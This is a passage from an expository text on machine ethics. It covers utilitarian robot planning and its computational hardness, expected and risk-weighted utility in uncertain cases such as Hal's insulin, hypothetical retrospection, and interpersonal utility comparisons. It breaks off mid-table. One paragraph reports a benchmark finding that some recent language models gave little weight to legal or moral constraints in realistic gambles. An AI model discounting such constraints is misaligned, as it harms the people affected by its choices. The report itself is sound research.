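*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* turns the definition into a search procedure. The program lists the conceivable states from the highest score to the lowest and uses an ordinary planner to check whether each one can be reached. Here the best state, with a warm flat, a sound boiler and a treated neighbour, scores 12, but the robot's battery won't last through both jobs. The next state scores 6 and differs only in that the heating is off, so it also requires both jobs. The third scores 4, and the robot can reach it by going to the clinic.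 Since that state doesn't satisfy the goal, the program stops and returns "Impermissible". If the robot then does nothing, it brings about the worst of the three outcomes.

An act utilitarian would accept the result and send the robot to the neighbour. But in a large city the robot could nearly always do more good elsewhere, and Rosa may not want it to abandon her boiler every time it could.

The designer could compare only plans that achieve the assigned goal. The repair would then be permissible, but so would some plans for terrible goals. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles* discusses the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a former jewel thief uses his care robot to return to burglary. If the robot compares a burglary only with other burglaries, the least harmful one is permissible.

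Some recent software makes plans for a fixed goal in this way. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype in which the user enters a planning problem and general principles such as beneficence or privacy. A language model drafts specific ethical rules, which the user corrects, and the user rates the importance of the rules' ethical features from 1 to 5. The system converts the rules into action costs, and an ordinary planner looks for a way to achieve the goal. Because costs add up over the plan, a harm can count even if a later action repairs it. The user can also compare the resulting plan with one made without the rules. But both plans pursue the same goal, so the user would not learn from either that the robot should have gone to the clinic.

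### Why a perfect check is so hard

Scoring a given plan is easy. The computer follows the actions one by one and adds up the utilities at the end. To compare two plans, it does this twice. Grandi and colleagues prove that such comparisons take polynomial time in their framework, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Making sure that no other possible plan is better is much harder.

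Stenseke shows that the number of plans grows quickly, even if the agent can use each action only once and an infallible oracle gives it the value of any plan. With n available actions, there are 2ⁿ - 1 possible combinations. If order also matters, the number grows roughly like n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

| Available actions | Plans if order is irrelevant | Plans if order matters |
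|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 3.6 trillion |

Lindner and colleagues prove that deciding whether a plan is permissible on the utilitarian principle is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it, so a fast method for solving one would yield fast methods for the whole class. Almost all computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. If they are right, no program can solve a PSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time, even one that doesn't try every plan.

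The first step of the proof is to show that a modest amount of memory is enough. To prove that a plan is impermissible, one needs a better state and a route that leads to it. A program could guess the route one action at a time, storing only the current state. With thirty yes-or-no variables there are more than a billion possible states, but each fits in 30 bits. Real computers can't rely on guessing correctly, but by a standard theorem they can replace the guessing with a systematic search that still needs only a polynomial amount of memory, though it may take an extremely long time.

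The proof then shows that the check is as hard as planning in general, which researchers already knew to be PSPACE-complete. It starts with any planning problem, such as whether a robot can get a particular crate to the door of a crowded warehouse. It then adds two lamps that are worth 1 point each when lit, and makes everything else worth 0. The robot can light the first lamp at any time, but the second only when the crate is at the door.

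The plan "light the first lamp" scores 1, and the only way to do better is to light both lamps for a score of 2. The plan is therefore impermissible exactly when the robot can get the crate to the door. A fast way to check whether the plan is permissible would also be a fast way to solve the warehouse problem, and the same argument applies to every other planning problem.

In this construction, the better state also has the first lamp lit, so the better plan still achieves the robot's assigned goal if that goal is to light the lamp. Comparing only plans that achieve the goal, as Rosa might prefer, would therefore not make the check easier in the worst case.

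By contrast, a computer can check a plan for intrinsically bad actions in polynomial time. The designer marks each such action with a negative utility, and the computer looks up every action in the plan, so a plan with 20 actions takes 20 look-ups. In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, the only way to stop the tram is to push a man off a bridge in front of it. Lindner and colleagues give pushing a utility of -1, so one look-up is enough to reject the plan. The utilitarian score leaves out this -1 because it counts only facts, and is 4 for pushing and -4 for doing nothing, as in the lever case. The check is fast because the designer has already made the moral judgement and the computer doesn't compare the plan with alternatives. The do-no-harm and double-effect principles from the same paper are probably of intermediate difficulty (co-NP-complete), since a checker may have to consider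 every combination of the plan's actions or effects, but no other plans.

Plans are even harder to compare when their outcomes depend on what other people do. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) describes a childcare robot that shares out toys between Adam and Beth without knowing what the children will do, so each of its plans can have many outcomes. Comparing two plans by their worst outcomes is PSPACE-complete, and so is comparing them by their best, even when both plans are given. Comparing worst outcomes also doesn't help this robot choose, because they are equally bad for every plan: whatever the robot does, Adam could block all of its moves while Beth takes toys from the others.

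### Searching for a good plan in practice

These results concern the worst case. A computer can compare the two outcomes of the trolley problem instantly, and Stenseke points out that exponential growth is no major concern if the problem is sure to stay small. For larger problems, designers can borrow from oversubscription planning, a branch of planning research with nearly the same task, which is to find the plan whose final state has the highest utility within a given resource limit. The name refers to having more worthwhile goals than the resources allow, as when a single battery can't cover both Rosa's boiler and her neighbour's injury.

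Finding the best plan can be hard even for simple problems of this kind. Katz and Mirkis restricted how the variables could influence one another and how many values each could have (*In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning*), and the problem remained hard under the strictest restrictions they examined.

Some methods are nevertheless guaranteed to find the best plan, given enough time and memory. Speck (2022), in *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions*, uses symbolic search, which processes whole sets of states at once by storing them in compact diagrams. Speck and Katz (2021), in *Symbolic Search for Oversubscription Planning*, proved that this method finds an optimal plan. In their tests, it compared favourably with the best existing methods, which examine states individually.

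Heuristic search uses an estimate, called a heuristic, to explore the most promising partial plans first. Katz and Keyder (2022), in *A\* Search and Bound-Sensitive Heuristics for Oversubscription Planning*, showed that A-star, a standard algorithm of this type, can solve oversubscription problems optimally if the estimate never understates how much utility a partial plan can still lead to. The program can then safely discard partial plans whose estimate is lower than a score it has already achieved. An estimate that is sometimes too low may save time, but the program could then discard the best plan. In Rosa's case, that would happen if the estimate left out the repair's utility as soon as the flat got cold.

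Speck found that even a perfect heuristic estimate can make symbolic search exponentially slower. For plans with uncertain outcomes, the planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* avoids searching the entire state space by exploring only options that stay within budget and look promising on at least one moral consideration.

Another approach is to compare only a limited set of candidate plans. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (2026) starts with a complete plan whose cost exceeds the budget and looks for the best way to shorten it to fit. The experiments set the budget at 25%, 50% or 75% of the original plan's cost. A larger budget can make a full search harder because it allows many more plans. When the program only shortens an existing plan, a larger budget changes the limit but not the size of the problem. But a shortened plan can include only actions from the original,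 so if the original consists of household jobs, no shortened version will take the neighbour to the clinic.

Comparing a plan with a limited set of candidates can prove that it is impermissible, since one better candidate is enough, but not that it is permissible, because a better plan may lie outside the set. A machine ethics module that approves the best of five candidates therefore hasn't applied the utilitarian principle as Lindner and colleagues define it. The comparison is still useful for answering questions. If Rosa asks why the robot didn't do something else, the robot can quickly score the alternative she suggests.

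The designer can also limit how far ahead the robot looks. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 1,000 three-step plans but ten billion ten-step plans. Winfield's consequence engine looked ten seconds ahead, which was enough to predict a robot falling into a hole. But a short horizon can bring back the original problem. If Rosa's robot looks one step ahead, it sees only the drop to -7 and leaves the boiler alone. If it looks two steps ahead, it also sees the score rise to 1. But if the repair needed five steps of preparation, a robot looking two steps ahead would again see only losses.

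None of these shortcuts shows how much better the best plan would have been. Stenseke imagines a dilemma in which the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation only 50. Grandi and colleagues conceded in 2022 that practical systems will often be unable to guarantee a best plan, and they called for faster algorithms that at least guarantee a plan within a certain distance of the best. For utility scores, that distance should be given in points, not as a percentage. Adding 100 to every score would raise Stenseke's values to 200 and 150. The approximation would then have three quarters of the best value instead of half, but it would still fall 50 points short.

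## How are plans compared when their outcomes are uncertain?

Lindner and colleagues' utilitarian principle compares final states, so the robot has to know which final state each plan leads to. Usually it doesn't, because the same plan can lead to several final states with different scores. For example, a repair may fail or a patient may react badly to a drug.

Some utilitarians would judge the plan by what actually happens, as with Alice's bus ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk tests this view, called actualism, on a bridge that has to carry one very heavy load and has a 50% chance of collapsing unless it is reinforced. If the people in charge don't reinforce it and the load gets across, actualism implies that they decided correctly, which few people would accept.

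Plans can instead be judged by their predicted consequences, but the verdict then depends on whose predictions count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism gives an example in which three members of a family each serve rotten meat that makes a child sick. Bob doesn't notice the rot, though he would have if he had paid attention. Carol notices and serves the meat anyway, hoping for the best. Don is too young to know that rotten meat is dangerous. If only foreseen consequences count, only Carol acted wrongly. If foreseeable consequences count, Bob did too, and if objectively likely consequences count, all three did. Designers who overlook an obvious hazard are in Bob's position, and their robot is in Don's.

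Builders can avoid part of this dispute, because the standard for judging whether an act is right can differ from the procedure for choosing it. A designer can believe that actual results make an act right and still have the robot maximise expected utility.

### Markov decision processes

Planners usually represent a series of choices with uncertain results as a Markov decision process. It has five parts:

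- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′;
- the reward R(s, a, s′) for that step, which can be negative;
- the horizon H, which is the number of steps before the problem ends.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent reached that state. If it matters whether a patient has already had one dose, the designer must include that in the state.

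The agent can't know in advance which states it will pass through, so it needs a policy, like the one the Utilibot's planner was meant to compute. The value of a policy π in state s at time t is

V(s, t) = ∑ P(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′, t + 1)]

where a is the action that π prescribes and the sum runs over every possible next state s′. Each term is the reward for the next step plus the value of everything after it, weighted by probability. At the horizon, V is 0.

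To find the best policy, the planner takes the highest value over all actions at each step instead of following a given policy π. This rule is called the Bellman equation. The planner solves it backwards from the last step, so it doesn't have to evaluate each policy separately. With two actions and 20 combinations of state and time, there are more than a million policies, but the planner needs only 40 calculations.

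### The lost insulin

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* works through a case from the philosophy of law. Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. His next delivery is two hours away, and he has a 0.6 probability of dying in each hour he waits. A death scores -10, and the theft itself scores 0.

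If Hal takes the insulin now, there are four possible results:

| Result | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal dies because there isn't enough insulin | 0.15 | -10 | -1.5 |
| Carla dies without her insulin | 0.15 | -10 | -1.5 |
| Both die | 0.1 | -20 | -2 |
| Expected utility | | | -5 |

The planner starts with the second hour. If Hal is still alive and waits again, the expected utility is

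0.6 × (-10) + 0.4 × 0 = -6

Taking the insulin at that point scores -5, as before. The planner then moves back to the first hour, where waiting has a 0.6 probability of death and a 0.4 probability of reaching the second hour:

- wait both hours: 0.6 × (-10) + 0.4 × (-6) = -8.4
- wait one hour, then take it: 0.6 × (-10) + 0.4 × (-5) = -8
- take it now: -5

Hal survives both hours with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so he dies with probability 0.84, and the first figure is 0.84 × (-10) = -8.4. Delaying the theft by an hour helps very little, because Hal will probably die before he can carry it out.

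The best policy is to take the insulin now, but if Hal's hourly risk of death were below about 29%, waiting both hours would be better.

### What the average leaves out

Taking the insulin gives Hal and Carla each a 0.25 probability of death, while waiting gives Hal a 0.84 probability and Carla none. The scores, -5 for taking it and -8.4 for waiting, don't show that Hal would be moving some of his risk onto Carla, who never agreed to it. If the designer counted Carla's death more than 2.36 times as heavily as Hal's, waiting would score higher.

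The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks such differences matter. In *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007), he argues that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk by others, although strong reasons can override it. Without exceptions, this right would make social life impossible, since nobody could drive through a town where other people live. Hansson would therefore allow people to impose risks on each other as part of a system that benefits them all. I may expose Carla to the risk of my driving because she may expose me to the risk of hers. She gains nothing comparable from Hal's break-in, unless she could count on the same help in an emergency.

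An average also hides how widely the outcomes are spread. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give three bets with the same expected utility of 4.5:

| Bet | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% chance of winning 10 | 50% chance of losing 1 |
| B | 50% chance of winning 1,000,010 | 50% chance of losing 1,000,001 |
| C | One-in-a-million chance of winning 5,499,999 | Otherwise, losing 1 |

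An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. Many people would accept A and refuse B.

The entry on risk raises the same problem with deaths. One plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing fifty. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 for the first plan and 0.0005 for the second, so an agent that counts every death equally must prefer the second. Someone who wants to avoid large disasters may prefer the first. Expected utility theory allows this preference because it doesn't require equal scores for every death. The agent will prefer the first plan if its designer scores fifty deaths as more than 100 times as bad as one.

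Unfairness is harder to account for. Suppose a robot must either expose one person to a 0.9 probability of death or hold a lottery in which exactly one of a hundred people will die. The lottery spreads the risk much more fairly, but it makes a death certain. A robot whose utility function counts only deaths will never choose the lottery, whatever negative value the function assigns to a death. The designer would have to include the unfairness in the description of the outcome.

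Very small probabilities cause a different difficulty. Suppose someone adds to Hal's case a far-fetched chain of events in which the break-in leads to 400,000 deaths, and gives it a probability of one in a million. This lowers the score for taking the insulin from -5 to -9, so Hal should now wait. If the probability is one in ten million, the score falls only to -5.4 and he should take it. Hal's life therefore depends on which probability is used, although no one could tell the two apart.

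In the St. Petersburg game, which dates from 1713, a player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units of utility if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected utility (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite and the player should give up any finite amount to play. One remedy is to cap utility. Another is to treat very small probabilities as zero, but a robot that ignores a one-in-a-million danger every time it acts has a 63% chance of causing the harm at least once in a million actions.

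### The case for expected utility

One argument for maximizing expected utility is that it gives the best results in the long run. Hansson accepts this for some decisions. If a country expects 400 road deaths a year without compulsory seat belts and 300 with them, chance variations will largely even out, and the law will save about 100 lives a year. But Hal faces his choice only once, so chance has no series of outcomes over which to even out.

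John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an argument in 1944 that doesn't depend on repetition. It starts from four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences among lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) states them in roughly this form:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
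- **Transitivity:** if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if A is at least as good as B, then a chance of A is at least as good as the same chance of B, provided that the agent gets the same thing, C, otherwise.

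If an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This utility scale is cardinal, like the one for the holiday destinations.

The theorem gives a designer limited help. It derives utilities from preferences among lotteries, whereas the insulin planner starts with a utility of -10 for each death and derives its preferences from that. The axioms don't show that -10 and -20 are the right numbers, or that Hal's preferences should decide what happens to Carla.

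### The case for risk aversion

The economist Maurice Allais attacked the independence axiom in 1953 with two choices:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| 2 | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people prefer the certain million in choice 1 and the chance of $5 million in choice 2. No utility function fits both preferences. If the utility of nothing is set at 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller.

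Defenders of expected utility can say that most people are making a mistake. They can also say that someone who turns down a guaranteed million and gets nothing will feel regret, which makes that outcome worse than getting nothing when no guaranteed million was available. But if a theorist can add a new feeling to the description of an outcome whenever a preference doesn't fit the axioms, the axioms no longer rule out very much.

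The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that expected utility theory confuses two reasons for caution. One person prefers a certain cup of coffee to an even chance of two cups or none because she can't tolerate a second cup. Another would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but cares more about being sure of getting one. Only the first person values the second cup less. Buchak therefore adds a risk function r, which determines how much weight an agent gives to the better possibilities. With the outcomes arranged from worst to best, risk-weighted expected utility is

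REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ - u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ - u₂) + …

where p₂ is the probability of getting at least the second-worst outcome, p₃ of getting at least the third-worst, and so on. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is risk-averse. As *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) points out, two agents with the same probabilities and utilities can then disagree about the value of a gamble.

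For taking the insulin now, the worst outcome is -20. The probability of at least -10 is 0.9 and the probability of 0 is 0.6, so the score is -20 + 10 × r(0.9) + 10 × r(0.6). The same method gives the other scores:

| Policy | r(p) = p | r(p) = p² | r(p) = p³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it now | -5 | -8.30 | -10.55 |
| Wait one hour, then take it | -8 | -10.21 | -11.01 |
| Wait both hours | -8.4 | -9.74 | -9.96 |

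A moderately risk-averse agent still takes the insulin. A strongly risk-averse one waits, accepting an 84% chance that Hal dies to avoid a 10% chance that both die. This seems too cautious, so a designer who wants some risk aversion has to decide how much.

Risk aversion can also make an agent abandon its plan without learning anything it hadn't planned for. Suppose Carla's door is locked for the first hour, and r(p) = p². At the start, the agent prefers waiting both hours (-9.74) to taking the insulin after one (-10.21). But if Hal survives the first hour, taking the insulin scores -8.30 and waiting scores -8.40, so the agent takes it. If the agent foresaw this switch, it would prefer the door to stay locked. Critics regard such inconsistency as irrational, while defenders reply that it is avoidable or acceptable. It also means that a planner can no longer find the best overall policy by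 solving the Bellman equation backwards.

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two ways to choose an AI agent's attitude to risk. If the agent is its user's representative, it should copy the user's attitude. If it is more like a tool bought off the shelf, its developers should set or limit its attitude. Neither is enough for Hal's robot, because Carla is not the user or the developer.

Current language models seem to be moving towards risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Many of the newest models treated even realistic cases as purely numerical problems and gave little weight to legal or moral constraints. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse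 and more sensitive to context. All the gambles had even odds, so the results don't show how the models would treat a tiny chance of disaster.

### Hypothetical retrospection

Hansson proposes a different test. Before deciding, an agent imagines each way the decision could turn out and asks whether it could still defend the decision, using its present values and only the information it has now. This makes the test different from simply avoiding regret. Someone who turns down a risky investment may regret it when the company booms, but can still say that the decision was right at the time. Similarly, a factory owner can defend buying a fire alarm that never goes off.

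Hansson suggests finding, for each option, the outcome in which it would be hardest to justify. If one option is defensible in every outcome, he recommends choosing it. Otherwise, he recommends the option whose least defensible outcome is easiest to defend. The decision is still judged on today's information, but Hansson argues that picturing an accident, and the people it would hurt, makes the deliberation more serious and can change the result.

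Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this into an algorithm. For every possible outcome, the program generates an argument that the action leading to it was acceptable. An outcome of a different action defeats this argument if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Is the other outcome better according to the moral theory in use?
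2. Was the other action also the better choice beforehand, because it had a higher expected utility or a lower probability of breaking a rule?

The program then adds up the probabilities of each action's undefeated outcomes and picks the action with the highest total. For example, given a choice between an apple and a coin flip for a holiday in Hawaii, the program flips the coin. The argument for the apple fails because someone who chose it could have won the holiday, and the coin was the better bet. Someone who flipped the coin and lost would have been better off with the apple, but can reply that the coin was still the better bet.

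With a single utility scale, this procedure always agrees with expected utility. No argument for the action with the highest expected utility can fail, because no other action passes the second question. Any action with a lower expected utility has at least one outcome worse than the best action's best outcome, so at least one argument for it fails. The procedure therefore has the same problems as averaging unless the designer adds other moral considerations.

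In one test, a student asks an automated library for help the night before an exam. The system knows from other students' records which book would be useful, but recommending it would misuse their data. If it recommends the book, the student passes with probability 0.54, and the other students find out about the misuse with probability 0.05. If it doesn't, the student passes with probability 0.3.

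| What counts | Expected utility: recommend | Expected utility: ignore | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing: +1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing: +1; others find out: -1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing: +1; others find out: -5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |
| Secrecy matters immeasurably more than passing | – | – | Ignore |
| Passing: +1; misusing data is forbidden | – | – | Ignore |

In the last test, the ban defeats every argument for recommending the book. Ignoring the book remains defensible in the 30% of cases where the student passes anyway, so that option wins by 0.3 to 0. It would win even if passing were worth a million points, because the program counts only whether an argument fails, not how much is at stake. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with values that matter immeasurably more than others. These take priority however improbable they are, so an agent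 could give up a lifetime of free apples for a tiny chance of the holiday.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* extends the method from single actions to policies. In its larger version of Hal's case, each step takes ten minutes, a delivery comes after 200 minutes, and someone may catch Hal on the way. He can also leave money for Carla. The planner now minimises "non-acceptability", which is calculated by multiplying each outcome's probability by the number of successful attacks on it.

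| Moral considerations | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's well-being rank equally | Take the insulin | 0.109 |
| Hal's well-being comes first | Take the insulin | 0 |
| Carla's well-being comes first | Wait | 0 |
| Both rank equally with a ban on stealing | Take the insulin | 0.237 |
| Hal's well-being and a ban on stealing without compensation rank equally; Carla's comes second | Take it and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

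The researchers think the first figure, 0.237, is above zero because Hal may steal the insulin and die anyway, which would be hard to defend. They credit compensation with reducing the figure to 0.147, but Carla's well-being also ranked lower in the run with compensation, which may explain part of the drop.

Both programs depart from Hansson's proposal in two ways. Hansson wanted to limit how indefensible the worst outcome could be, but the programs weight each failure by its probability, so a very unlikely catastrophe hardly affects the choice. They also look back only from the end of each possible future, although Hansson wanted to judge the events along the way too. Judging those events would add to an already demanding calculation, since the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The researchers recommend their planner only for small problems that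 need close ethical scrutiny.

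## Can one person's gain be measured against another's loss?

The insulin planner gave Hal's death and Carla's death the same score, -10. The researchers chose to make the scores equal. They couldn't have derived this from Hal's or Carla's preferences, because a utility scale based on one person's preferences can have any zero and any unit, like a temperature scale.

This freedom is harmless as long as a robot serves only one person. But suppose a robot has one afternoon and can either repair Ann's bicycle (plan X) or tune Ben's piano (plan Y).

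| Plan | Ann | Ben | Total | Ben's numbers doubled | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: repair the bicycle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y: tune the piano | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At first, plan X beats plan Y by 1 to 0.6. Doubling Ben's numbers makes Y win by 1.2 to 1, even though Ben still prefers the same plans and would accept the same gambles.

Moving Ben's zero, however, does not change which total is higher. If the designer adds 10 to both of his numbers, both totals rise by 10. So the robot needs a common unit to add up utilities, but not a common zero. Choosing that unit amounts to an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss.

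### Robbins's doubts and Harsanyi's reply

Many English economists of the early twentieth century argued for redistribution by comparing one person's gain with another's loss. They reasoned that the more money someone has, the less she values an extra pound. A pound would therefore mean less to a rich person than to a poor one, and transferring it would raise total satisfaction. Robbins (1932), in *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, objected that the argument begins with how one person values different amounts of money, so its conclusion about two people needs separate support.

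Robbins didn't think science could compare one person's satisfaction with another's. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers tea to coffee, they can ask A or watch what A buys. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking won't help, because A and B may each claim to get more. Testing their blood "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins imagined a visitor who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. We couldn't prove this claim false, though we could call it hateful.

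Robbins thought it convenient for a democracy to assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. He objected only to presenting this assumption as a scientific finding. In a later comment, reprinted in a 1997 collection as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". A robot's designer who accepts Robbins's view can still compare one person's gain with another's loss, but must defend the comparison as a value judgement.

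The economist John Harsanyi thought Robbins and his followers had exaggerated the difficulty. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert can usually judge sensibly which of her friends would enjoy it most. Harsanyi (2008) argues in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that people's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experiences, so one set of psychological laws should in principle give anyone's utility from their resources and personal characteristics. We know these laws only roughly, and we often misjudge people from other cultures, but these errors don't make the comparisons meaningless. He admits that he might never be able to tell whether admirers of some very obscure abstract art really enjoy it or deceive themselves.

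This answers the visitor only in part. It requires him to name a characteristic that makes his caste more sensitive, but if choices were the only evidence, he could multiply his caste's utilities by ten and still predict the same choices. Harsanyi therefore needs other evidence, such as what people say and how they look. He must also assume that similar signs go with similar feelings, as most people do without hesitation when they hear a child scream.

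### What happens without comparisons

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that ranking plans without any interpersonal comparisons leads to an impossibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* restates his conditions for a rule that turns people's welfare scores into one overall ranking:

- the rule works for every possible set of scores;
- it ranks all the options, without cycles;
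- if everyone is better off under X than under Y, X ranks higher;
- the order of X and Y depends only on people's scores for X and Y;
- nobody is a dictator, whose preference always decides the ranking.

If there are more than two options and the scores show only the order of each person's preferences, no rule meets all five conditions. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that cardinal scales don't help unless they are comparable between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) explain why in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. A comparison of two options uses only two numbers for each person, and changing the scale's unit and zero can turn those into any other two numbers in the same order, so the size of the gap between them carries no information.

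The proof is short if the rule must also treat people alike, which is a stronger demand than having no dictator. Take three outcomes:

| Outcome | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0.5 | 2 |

Plan P gives Ann 1 and Ben 0, and plan Q gives Ann 0 and Ben 1. They differ only in who gets the 1, so they must tie. Halving Ann's numbers and adding 0.5, while doubling Ben's, leaves P unchanged but turns Q into R, which gives Ann 0.5 and Ben 2. If the units and zero points of their scales are arbitrary, this rescaling can't break the tie, so P must also tie with R. Q then ties with R, although both Ann and Ben are better off in R.

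A robot that always follows Ann's preferences avoids the contradiction because it never has to compare her with anyone, but if it is supposed to serve both people, it has to make some comparison.

### Which comparison each rule needs

Sen's framework classifies rules by the information they use. A comparison of levels shows whether Ann is worse off than Ben, and a comparison of differences shows whether Ann's gain is larger than Ben's loss. A third kind shows whether a person is above or below a shared zero, which might mark the point where life is no longer good for that person.

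| Rule | What must be comparable |
|---|---|
| Choose the largest total | Differences |
| Choose the plan that is best for whoever is worst off (maximin) | Levels |
| Choose the largest total, but count scores below zero double | Differences, and a shared zero |

Maximin does not use the size of anyone's gain, but its result depends on where each person's utility scale has its zero. If the designer adds 10 to both of Ben's numbers in the bicycle case, Ann is the worst-off person under both plans, so the robot repairs her bicycle. If the designer subtracts 10 instead, Ben is worst off, so the robot tunes his piano.

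When both levels and differences are comparable, a theorem that Eric Maskin proved in 1978, reported by Blackorby and Bossert, supports using the plain total. For three or more people, adding up utilities is the only rule that disregards people's identities, ranks an outcome higher when someone gains and nobody loses, avoids abrupt changes in ranking when utilities change slightly, and gives no influence to people whom the choice doesn't affect. The theorem also requires the ranking to stay the same if everyone's scale gets the same new unit and zero. That requirement excludes rules that count suffering double, because they depend on where the zero lies. Someone who thinks there is a real dividing line between a bad life and a good one can therefore reject the argument.

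### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi had given a different argument for adding in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It uses risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present it with these premises:

1. The overall ranking of prospects, from better to worse, satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
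2. So does the ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The conclusion is that overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant in the general form that Mongin (1994) gives.

To see why, suppose a robot hands out fruit. Ann and Ben both like coconuts least, so a coconut scores 0 for each of them. The robot can toss a coin in two ways:

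| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann gets an apple, Ben a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Separately | Ann gets an apple, Ben a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Ben a strawberry |

Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both gambles, and Ben has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The gambles are equally good for each of them, so by the third premise they are equally good overall. By the first premise, the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes. If U is overall utility and two coconuts score 0,

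½ U(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½ U(apple, coconut) + ½ U(coconut, strawberry)

Multiplying by two gives

U(apple, strawberry) = U(apple, coconut) + U(coconut, strawberry)

As long as Ben has a coconut, only Ann's fruit makes a difference, so the overall ranking has to agree with hers, even about gambles. This is possible only if U(apple, coconut) is some fixed number w times Ann's utility for the apple. Similarly, U(coconut, strawberry) is some number v times Ben's utility for the strawberry. Therefore

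U(apple, strawberry) = w × Ann's utility + v × Ben's utility

An egalitarian would probably reject the third premise. Tossing for the fruit together never leaves one person with a treat and the other with a coconut, while tossing separately always does. Someone who thinks this inequality is bad in itself will prefer tossing together.

The theorem's premises don't determine the values of w and v. In the bicycle case, with Ben's original numbers, the robot should tune the piano if v is more than 5/3 of w, but the theorem doesn't settle whether it is. Greaves accepts in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

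Gustafsson and Kowalczyk obtain equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. But to apply this principle, one must already be able to tell whether Ann's level in one outcome is the same as Ben's in another. Harsanyi thought that anyone who is impartial and satisfies his premises must act as if she made interpersonal comparisons, even if she lacks the facts to make them objectively. Even if he is right, two designers who act this way could choose different weights.

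### Does the sum measure well-being?

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, also objected that Harsanyi's utilities are derived from rankings of gambles and need not measure how well off people are. Suppose it is better for a person to have five units of well-being for certain than an even chance of ten or none, much as in Broome's example of the enjoyable hour. Her utility must then rise more slowly than her well-being, perhaps as its square root.

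| Well-being of Ann and Ben | Total well-being | Total utility (square roots) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 4.47 |
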